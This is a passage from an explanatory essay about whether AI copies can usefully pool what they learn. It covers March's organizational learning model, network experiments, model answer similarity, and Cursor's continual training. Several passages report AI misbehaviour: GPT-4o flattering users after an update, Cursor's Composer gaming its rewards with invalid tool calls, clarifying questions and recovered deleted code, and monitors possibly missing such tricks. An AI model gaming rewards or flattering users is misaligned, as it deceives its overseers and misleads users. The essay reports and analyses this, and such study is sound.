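The CooperBench results allow a crude estimate of how much a perfect channel could recover. Pairs of agents succeeded on 25 percent of tasks and single agents on roughly 50 percent, so having to coordinate lowered success by about 25 points. Khatua and colleagues attributed 58 percent of the failures they examined to failed communication or broken commitments. Suppose perfect transmission eliminated all of these, because each agent could see exactly what the other had done. If they account for the same share of the lost points, pairs would succeed on about 40 percent of tasks, which is still worse than a single agent.

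The estimate could be too pessimistic. An agent that ignores a written plan might take it into account if it arrived as part of the agent's own working memory. The experiments with caches don't test this, because their agents worked on self-contained questions and had no shared project to change. A cache also goes out of date once the sender edits another file, just as a message would.

The amount each copy would have to take in also grows with the number of copies. If $n$ copies each produce $s$ tokens of new work an hour, a copy must take in $(n-1)s$ tokens an hour to keep up with all the others' work. With 1,000 copies producing 10,000 tokens each, that is about 10 million, enough to fill a two-million-token context every 12 minutes. Receiving caches saves the copy from processing the text, but in LatentMAS the entries still take up space in its working memory. *When the Mythical Man-Month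 Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents leveled off or reversed. Large organizations of copies would therefore need to choose what to pass on, however good the channel was.

Patel raises a related doubt in a footnote to his own essay, where he suggests that firms may want AI systems to keep communicating in discrete tokens, though not necessarily in human language, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into "actual insight". He compares this with leaders who have to make people keep things simple. Carlini followed a similar rule in the compiler project. His tests printed only a few lines and saved the details in log files, because longer output would have filled the copies' contexts with useless text.

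In the cache experiments, by contrast, the wider channel gave better answers than a written analysis. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, this held even for inputs of more than 8,000 tokens, where the receiving model scored 30.7 percent with the cache and 25.6 percent with a written analysis. But both models had read the same input and had a single task to complete. A copy reporting on a week of work has far more to leave out, and its colleagues have less room to take it in. It could send a short message and keep the full record available, as with Carlini's log files, but its colleagues would then have to recognize when the message left out something they needed.

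## Whether rapid sharing leaves a population with too little variety

Even if copies could share everything they learn, sharing it quickly might leave the organization knowing less in the end. Members who learn fast from one another soon hold the same beliefs and then have nothing more to teach each other. Most research on this problem uses simulations or human volunteers, and the evidence about AI systems is newer and more disputed.

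### March's model of an organization

March (1991) made the best-known version of the argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He simulated an organization with a set of official beliefs, which he called its code. In a real firm, the code would consist of rules, procedures and norms.

Reality in the model is a list of facts, each with a true value of 1 or −1. For every fact, each member starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The code starts with no opinion on anything. In each period, beliefs change in two ways:

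1. Members learn from the code. Where the code holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability $p_1$.
2. The code changes to match the best members, meaning those who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this group disagrees with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k$$

$k$ is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. A high $p_1$ means members absorb official beliefs quickly, and a high $p_2$ means the organization learns quickly from its best members.

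To see how this can go wrong, suppose there are three members and five facts, the true value of every fact is 1, and $p_2$ is 0.9.

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Fact 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cal | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Code after round 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

In the first round the code is empty, so nobody can learn from it. All three members know more than the code contains and all three disagree with it, so $k$ is 3. The code therefore adopts the majority view of each fact with probability $1-0.1^3$, or 99.9 percent. It ends up correct on three facts and wrong on the two that only Ana knew.

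Now suppose members learn first in the second round, and learn perfectly ($p_1 = 1$). Ana gives up her mistaken belief about fact 4, but also her correct beliefs about facts 3 and 5. The average member improves from 2.67 correct facts to 3. But everyone now agrees with the code, so no member has more correct beliefs than the code contains, and the organization stays at three correct facts permanently.

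Ana's beliefs have an 83 percent chance of still being more accurate than the code's after that round of training if $p_1$ is 0.1, and a 17 percent chance if it is 0.9. If she keeps all her beliefs, the code adopts her belief about each disputed fact with probability 0.9, which raises its average score from 3 to 3.9. The average stays below 5 because the code will probably copy her mistake too.

March ran the full model with 30 facts and 50 members, and averaged 80 runs. When members learned faster from the code, the organization settled sooner but usually on less accurate beliefs. It learned most when the code changed quickly to match the best members and the members were slow to adopt the code. For any given average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group whose members all learned at that speed. The slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, and the fast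 learners got most of the benefit.

That creates a problem for a human firm, since nobody has much reason to learn slowly while colleagues learn fast. An owner of AI copies could update some of them less often. But the usual method of averaging weight changes sets $p_1$ to 1 at every exchange, because each copy replaces its weights with the new average. Any variety then has to come from what the copies learn separately between exchanges.

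Exact copies also hold the same beliefs from the start, whereas the members of March's organization start with different beliefs and converge over time. The copies may still give different answers because of randomness or different contexts, but no copy's weights contain a belief that the others lack and could learn.

In March's model, members never observe reality, so they learn nothing new once they all agree. AI copies doing real work see programs crash and customers complain, so they can discover that a shared belief is wrong. March's result therefore applies best where such feedback is slow or hard to interpret, as in corporate strategy.

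### Why some turnover can help

March also let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits who had random beliefs. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge. But when members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, because recruits occasionally knew something the code lacked, while long-serving members mostly knew what it already contained. When members learned slowly, turnover only did harm.

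Turnover mattered more when reality changed. In one simulation, each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody's beliefs changed again. Even an organization that was right about everything when it stopped learning would be right about only 56 percent of the facts 50 periods later, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Replacing a tenth of the members each period, on average, kept the code moderately accurate.

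An AI organization can't get this benefit by replacing one copy with another that has the same weights. March points out that recruits whose beliefs are close to the code contribute less variety, and a fresh copy already has everything that training put into the code. A model from another developer would be more like an outside recruit, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes.

The lack of turnover protects knowledge, but it also removes a source of disagreement that a firm with thorough training may need. Copies that get good feedback from their work need turnover less, because they can notice a change in the world without a newcomer's help.

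### Networks that spread good ideas too fast

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), using simulated agents that learn directly from one another. Each agent copies the best solution among the agents it is connected to if that solution is better than its own. Otherwise it tries a small change to its own. Agents did better at first in efficient networks, where good solutions spread quickly, but on complex problems less efficient networks did better in the long run.

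Researchers often picture such a problem as a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. An easy problem has one hill, so anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top, but a complex problem has many. If everyone quickly joins whoever is currently highest, the whole group can end up on top of a low hill, where every small step leads down. Agents who hear about that hill later have more time to find a higher one.

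*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested a related idea on 144 students at the University of Montpellier. They played a computer game in groups of six, and each tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. They began with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which allowed 56 combinations. Two of these produced a new ingredient, one on path A and one on path B. Each new ingredient made better remedies possible and could lead to the next one on its path. After the third ingredient, a player could progress only by combining the two paths.

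Every player had 72 trials. In 12 groups, players saw after each trial what all five others had made. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. Players then took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
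|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 6 | 11 |
| Third ingredient on path B | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them, and all seven were partly connected. If the type of connection had made no difference, all the successes would have been in partly connected groups in only about one in 440 experiments.

The fully connected groups failed because their members learned well from each other. In almost 70 percent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. This helped the group advance along one path but made the other less attractive, since anyone who started over would earn less for a while. These groups found their best remedies after only 35 trials on average and didn't explore the alternative in the remaining time.

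Many inventions combine ideas that developed separately. Derex and Boyd give the example of the bench vise, which joins a screw to a lever. If an AI organization's problems also require such combinations, it could do worse by moving every copy to the best current method as soon as one copy finds it.

### When fast sharing is better

These results depend on the problem and the deadline. Fully connected groups had the better remedies in the first half of the experiment, so a firm that must fix a fault by Friday should probably tell every copy about the best fix so far. Fast sharing also works well on easy problems, where groups can't get stuck on an inferior solution.

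Rapid sharing can work on complex problems too. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people searched a map with many peaks, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd think this is because players could jump anywhere on the map, so one lucky guess could move a group off a poor peak. In their own game, players could reach the best remedies only through a series of earlier discoveries. That game may be a better model of designing a machine, and the map a better model of choosing its settings.

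Small isolated groups can also lose skills, which could not happen in the game, where recipes were easy to learn and nobody could forget one. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of connection to be best. A review article, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, reports the same from simulations, in which too many links reduced variety and too few kept people from combining their discoveries. Stored weights and records would protect AI copies from much of the loss of skills, so they could perhaps tolerate more isolation than people can.

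The human evidence on whether slower sharing helps remains mixed. *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation*, a dissertation, describes earlier experiments this way. Its own experiment varied how efficiently teams in an online data science competition could share information, and the less efficient networks did better on a complex problem.

Separation also doesn't help if everyone makes the same choices anyway. In three of the twelve partly connected groups, all three pairs happened to follow the same path, so they had nothing to combine. This is the proportion expected if each pair is equally likely to take either path. If each pair had a 90 percent chance of choosing path A, it would happen 73 percent of the time. AI copies that are more similar to begin with would therefore gain less from working apart.

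### How alike AI answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers are when a request has many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They took 100 such requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models, describing 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the vectors were. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

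When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that a team of different models may therefore have less variety than it seems.

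Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score much higher because they share a topic and a format. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8.

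Some of the effect remains after this correction. In one of the original tests, 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

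They also checked the best-known example from the original study, in which the models' metaphors for time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, of which 90.2 percent mentioned a river and only 3.3 percent weaving. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. The rest varied widely, though much of that variety came from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply have learned a human habit. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the new test.

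For an organization that solves problems, it matters whether copies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Some questions contain a tempting wrong answer that would fool many people too, so these results don't show that models are more alike than human experts. They do mean that a model from another developer is a less independent check than one might expect.

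Correlated errors limit what a firm can gain by asking many copies the same question. If the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$, then averaging the estimates of $n$ copies is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and a million copies are still worth only five. Patel's argument that a larger population will have more ideas therefore needs the additional copies to think differently, as he later predicted they would once they had learned from different jobs.

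### A mistake that reached everyone

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered ChatGPT users and often endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, so a model trained on their pooled ratings can learn to please them instead of giving accurate answers.

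More data would not have fixed this, because the ratings tended to err in the same direction. OpenAI's standard tests and its trials with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Like Ana, the testers held a correct minority view that the official judgment didn't reflect.

OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. Central updates spread the error quickly but also let OpenAI correct it quickly. Unlike the hidden corruption that Sutton warned about, this fault was easy to notice because users posted examples of it.

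### Keeping variety on purpose

An owner of AI copies could keep some variety among them by dividing them into branches that share lessons internally but only occasionally with other branches, as the pairs did in the Montpellier game. The best evidence that this helps comes from studies of people and from simulations, while experiments with AI training mostly measure the drawbacks of separation.

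Dividing a population into separate branches may reduce performance only slightly. Since 64 DiLoCo workers did barely better than eight, eight separate branches of eight should each do nearly as well as all 64 together. But the workers were learning to predict text, and the experiments didn't test whether separation led to discoveries that close contact would have prevented.

Running many branches can also make up for a shared inclination. If each branch has a 90 percent chance of choosing the same path, three branches will all choose it 73 percent of the time, but 20 branches will all choose it only 12 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the branches choose independently, and adding branches helps only if the alternative isn't extremely rare. A thousand branches would probably all miss an approach that each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying.

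Owners could increase those chances by giving copies different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five produced more varied answers by most of their measures. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could have been chance. Instructions may therefore make copies use their less common ideas more often without giving them many new ones. The researchers gave every model the same wording in each test, so a team whose members get different instructions might do better. They also didn't test whether the more varied answers were any good.

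Giving copies different work can be more effective than asking them to be original. When Carlini's copies were all working on the same bug, he varied which files each one compiled, and they found different bugs.

An owner can also use variety by selecting among copies. In a second model, March considered organizations competing to come first. With many competitors, an organization's chance of winning depends less on its average performance and more on how much its performance varies. The same applies to an owner who runs many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one group of 100 copies produces designs that score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 65 with a standard deviation of 6. If the scores follow a bell curve and the attempts are independent, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The first group's best design will score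 about 75, and the second group's about 80.

However, the owner has to be able to tell which design is best, which is easy if a program can measure the design's speed but hard if the design is a ten-year business plan. If the owner has to pick an attempt at random, the first group is better. Selection also reduces variety when the owner copies the winner and discards the rest, so it may be worth keeping a weaker branch that took a different path.

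AI organizations have an advantage here because they can archive old weights. In March's model, Ana's correct beliefs disappear when she adopts the code, but a saved version of an AI copy would preserve its minority view, so the organization could recover it if someone later suspected that the majority was wrong.

Bringing branches back together is harder than sharing recipes in the Montpellier game, where a visitor could read another pair's recipe and use it at once. After branches have trained separately for months, their weights may no longer average well. More time apart may create more useful differences between them, but it also makes them harder to combine.

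Keeping the branches separate also wastes time by delaying useful lessons. Suppose 1,000 copies work in ten equal branches that exchange lessons every four weeks, and one branch finds a shortcut that saves each copy an hour a week. The other 900 copies wait two weeks on average, which wastes 1,800 hours. An owner could avoid most of this waste by sharing some lessons immediately and delaying others. A security fix or a customer's date format should go immediately to every copy that needs it, since nobody gains from rediscovering it. A promising but unproven way to design the next product could stay in one branch for a while, so that the others have time to find something better.

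## What deployed systems pool today, and what pooling costs

An owner who has decided which lessons to share must still collect them and get permission to use them. Cursor, an AI coding program, is a well-documented commercial example of this pooling. Its maker has retrained one model on the behavior of many users, sometimes several times a day. Other companies sell models whose learning stays with one customer.

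### One model that learns from many programmers

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which they can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the method, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If $a$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

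$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by staying silent unless the user has at least a one in four chance of accepting.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar work, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is 1.01. Most of the improvement came from dropping suggestions people didn't want. That helps nearly every programmer, but it is much less than learning a job.

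Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests whether the new version does anything worse than the old one, and releases it if the results are good. Because each version is in use so briefly, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is training, which avoids much of the problem of learning from an older model's behavior.

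Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error. They suggest that a developer can safely turn ordinary use into small improvements, but Cursor didn't compare the pooled model with models that each learned from a single customer.

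The method is pooled training rather than the averaging that Hinton describes. The five-hour cycle depends on quick feedback, and users usually react to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks, though it should be clearer because users will be judging finished work.

Cursor has supplemented its customers' experience with synthetic tasks. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many of these as Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the program's tests score the model's attempt to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a larger model, built with SpaceX's AI division, whose training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Even with that data, the developers had to design harder problems, because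 a model stops learning from tasks it can already do. This fits Patel's expectation that each additional copy's experience will add less. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Most developers pool more slowly. Jain wrote that other providers usually gave users a new model only every few months. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary from August 2026, says that current agents learn continually only through text memory. That is broadly right for lessons an agent learns during use, but Cursor had already shown that updating weights from live use was practical for at least one product.

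### One driver in many cars

Robotaxis should be an easier case, because most traffic rules apply on every street. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can send a correction to its whole fleet as a software update. In December 2025 it recalled its driving software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. Waymo could easily distribute that update but still had to find out whether it worked.

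Waymo also tests its cars in a new city before they carry the public there. Reusing the shared driver takes less work than training a new one, but local roads and habits can still expose faults that didn't appear in earlier cities.

### Whose experience a developer may use

Cursor can't train on everything its users do. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on data from customers who turn on a setting called Privacy Mode, but it may use the code, prompts and edits of those who turn it off. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same rule in a version it captured in September 2026. Zed, a rival code editor, trains on users' data only if they opt in, which they can do for a single conversation by rating a response.

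The users who allow training may not be typical. A bank has more reason to turn Privacy Mode on than a student does, so a pooled model could learn least about the work its owner values most. Adding users wouldn't correct this if the new ones made the same choices.

By late 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all train on consumers' conversations, depending on each user's settings, but by default they did not train on business customers' data. A copy that learned accounting at a real firm, as in Patel's example, would be learning from business use. The experience his argument depends on is therefore largely data that developers have promised not to train on by default.

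Competing clients have good reason to insist on such promises. Suppose copies of one model work for two companies bidding on the same contract. Both companies could benefit from a lesson about how to format a bid, but a lesson about how low one of them will bid would be a serious leak. If the developer trains the shared weights on what both copies learned, nobody can inspect the weights to confirm that they contain only the formatting lesson.

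Pathways AI predicts a cycle in which a company lets its AI copies diverge, merges them and sends them out again. A "CEO agent" might then have knowledge from every department. But Pathways AI also predicts that security and privacy concerns will prevent merging between firms, and that departments will keep some information from each other even within one firm. Internal data would give large firms an advantage over small ones. With a system like FlexOlmo, each owner would still have to decide which rivals may use its part of the model.

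Distrust between companies can also cut off access to the model itself. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It proposed a cutoff date of November 12 but, according to Engadget, temporarily extended access that day. A customer that had adapted its instructions and notes to OpenAI's models would have to adapt them again to another supplier's, as it would if OpenAI had retired the models.

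### Learning that stays with one customer

Several companies now offer training within a single firm, where permission is easier to get. Mistral AI sells Forge, a system for training models on an organization's own documents, code and operating records. Scale AI describes a project to turn a professional-services firm's past engagements into a system that improves with each new one. The firm's junior staff now learn by shadowing, and quality often depends on a few senior experts. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a startup that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that it contains what a longtime employee would know about the company. These descriptions come from sellers and an investor, so they are better evidence of demand than of results.

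Trajectory is building a general platform for this kind of learning. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* that the company will train agents on signals such as customers' corrections and retries. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, customers decide which data enters training, and new versions must pass the customers' tests and approval procedures.

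Trajectory plans to put only some lessons into the weights. In *Continual Learning*, a talk hosted by Sequoia Capital, co-founder Karanam sorts lessons by how widely they apply and whether they belong in the model.

| Lesson | Who needs it | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|
| A certain way of calling a tool keeps failing | Everyone | The model's weights |
| A company has been delisted from the stock exchange | Anyone whose task involves that company | Information available in the context |
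| One user never wants the agent to use a subagent (a helper for part of a task) | That user | The user's context |
| One organization has its own way of working | That organization | Learning specific to the organization |

This resembles ShareMem's division between procedures and preferences. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, because some write code differently from most users.

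Keeping the learning local has a drawback too, because one customer supplies less data than many do together. Pathways AI warns that reinforcement learning needs so many examples that one user's data may produce disappointing gains. Cursor uses billions of tokens in each cycle, far more than a small firm could provide in five hours. More detailed feedback, such as the edits that Wang and colleagues' agents learned from, may partly make up for the smaller amount of data.

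Karanam suggests a way to pool learning across customers without training on their records. A developer would measure the general patterns in a customer's data, generate artificial data with similar patterns and compare the two. The artificial data might preserve common types of request but leave out the odd case that taught a copy something new. If it reproduced that case closely enough to teach the same lesson, it might also reveal whose case it was. The method is therefore more promising for common skills than for rare, local ones.

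### The work behind a shared lesson

Once a developer has permission, it has to record enough of the work to learn from it. Karanam says many companies save an agent's main actions but throw away its tool calls and what its subagents did. A tool may also reply only "Done", which leaves no record of what it changed. He wants developers to be able to replay any task a user has given an agent, but calls this a large engineering challenge. Without a replay, the developer may know that a customer was unhappy but be unable to check whether a new version would have done better.

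Next, the developer has to judge whether the agent's work succeeded. Karanam points out that programmers often accept whatever an agent writes and discover several changes later that it broke something. He considers ratings very noisy and prefers corrections, which show what the right answer would have been. A user who leaves without correcting the agent gives the developer a reason to discourage what it did, but no example of what to do instead.

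A measure can also reward the wrong thing even when the data is accurate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained its coding assistant to maximize its acceptance rate. It then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much of the suggested text users kept.

Composer exploited two such gaps in Cursor's rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks more readily than a simulation does, because users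 complain when they don't get what they need. That is true of obvious failures, but users may like other faults, as some liked GPT-4o's flattery.

Even a correct score for the whole task may not show which step mattered. A Composer attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, that mistake, one among hundreds of calls, barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to do without the hint, using a local version of Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation. This makes the feedback much more precise, but something still has to find the mistake and produce the right hint.

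Combining the lessons takes computation, and more of it when feedback is noisy. Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress even with fresh data from the current version. If users' reactions became less reliable, the team would have to collect more data or accept slower improvement.

Pooling more data makes testing harder, because test material can end up in the training data. An earlier copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, one of the tests Cursor had used to check new versions of Composer. The company couldn't tell how large the advantage was and left the result out of its comparison. Karanam recommends drawing tests from customers' real work, which makes them more relevant. But the developer then has to keep those cases out of training, so the model can't learn from some of the most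 useful experience.

The last step is release, where small risks add up faster when updates are frequent. Suppose one update in ten makes something important worse, and tests catch 95 percent of these. One update in 200 then reaches users with a serious fault. A developer that releases a new version every few months would average decades between such faults, while one that releases every five hours would average about six weeks.

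Faults will also be harder to trace if developers update several parts of a system at once. Karanam wants learning to cover the weights, the context and the software around the model, with the platform choosing where each lesson goes. Bing Liu told Transformer that when several learning systems run in parallel and something goes wrong, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes." He was discussing new kinds of model, but the same difficulty applies to a product whose notes and weights both changed overnight.

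### When a lesson is worth pooling

A simple rule brings these costs together with the question of how widely a lesson applies. Let $N$ be the number of copies, $p$ the share of them to which the lesson applies, $v$ its average value to each of those copies and $C$ the cost of integrating it. Pooling is worthwhile if

$$N\,p\,v > C$$

Suppose there are 10,000 copies, a lesson is worth 5 dollars to each copy that can use it, and integrating it costs 2,000 dollars. If 1 percent of the copies can use the lesson, it is worth 500 dollars in total and the owner should not pool it. If 70 percent can use it, it is worth 35,000 dollars, far more than the cost of integration. The break-even point is 4 percent.

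These numbers are only illustrative, and the rule depends on the value sharing adds, $v$. For example, $v$ was about zero for agents that already knew the websites in Hu's test. $v$ must also include only the value a lesson adds while it stays true.

Copying raises $N$, but this makes a lesson more valuable only if the lesson applies to some of the new copies. If the new copies do the same mix of work as the old ones, a lesson that applies to 1 percent of a million copies would be worth 50,000 dollars. If the lesson concerns one customer who uses 100 copies, adding copies elsewhere raises $N$ and lowers $p$ by the same factor, so the total stays at 500 dollars. The owner should then put a note where those 100 copies will read it, which might cost almost nothing.

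The owner can also spread the cost over many lessons. Suppose a training cycle has a fixed cost of 40,000 dollars, and checking and adding each lesson costs 100 dollars more. A single lesson would cost 40,100 dollars, but in a batch of 1,000 each would cost 140. The lesson worth 500 dollars would then be worth more than it costs. Cursor benefits from this because it turns billions of tokens into one update without pricing each lesson separately. However, the more lessons an update contains, the harder it is to tell which one caused a regression.

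So far the rule treats a lesson as harmless where it doesn't apply. If it costs each of the other copies an amount $h$, the condition becomes

$$N\bigl[p\,v-(1-p)\,h\bigr] > C$$

Suppose the harm is also 5 dollars. A lesson that applies to 70 percent of the copies is still worth 20,000 dollars, down from 35,000. One that applies to 30 percent goes from a gain of 15,000 dollars to a loss of 20,000. Adding copies increases that loss, and it would remain even if integration were free. To avoid it, the owner would first have to teach the model when the lesson applies, which lowers $h$ but adds to $C$.

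### Whether AI will make pooling cheaper

An optimist can reply that $C$ will fall because AI will do the integration itself. Some of this has started. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a general instruction under human supervision. The computer scientist John Thickstun told CityNews that attempts to have AI models train new ones had brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. But much of integration is repetitive engineering, which may not require creative leaps.

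When Cursor worked on Grok 4.5, its engineers defined a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the training environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Monitoring agents also helped Cursor catch the model Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from a leftover file instead of working out the answer. Karanam says Trajectory uses an agent to choose most of the settings for a training run, leaving a customer with perhaps 15 minutes of work apart from waiting. He was promoting the product, but a large reduction in routine work is plausible.

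If AI cut the cost of integration from 2,000 dollars to 400, the lesson worth 500 dollars would justify that cost on its own, without being batched with others. Many lessons now too local or too small to share might become worthwhile, so the reply is a strong one.

More capable models can also make some of the work harder. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 discovered increasingly sophisticated ways around its tasks as it became more skilled. A monitoring agent would have to improve just as fast, and one built from the same model might miss the same problems. Other limits depend on people, and a better engineer, human or AI, can't remove them. A customer's five-year plan takes years to show its results, and the developer needs permission to train on a client's files.

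Easier integration would also make it easier to keep learning separate. If an agent could train and test a good model for each customer in an afternoon, the owner would have less reason to put every lesson into one model. The owner might pool the skills that nearly everyone needs and give each firm its own model for the rest. Individual copies would then learn more, but many of the boundaries between human firms would remain.
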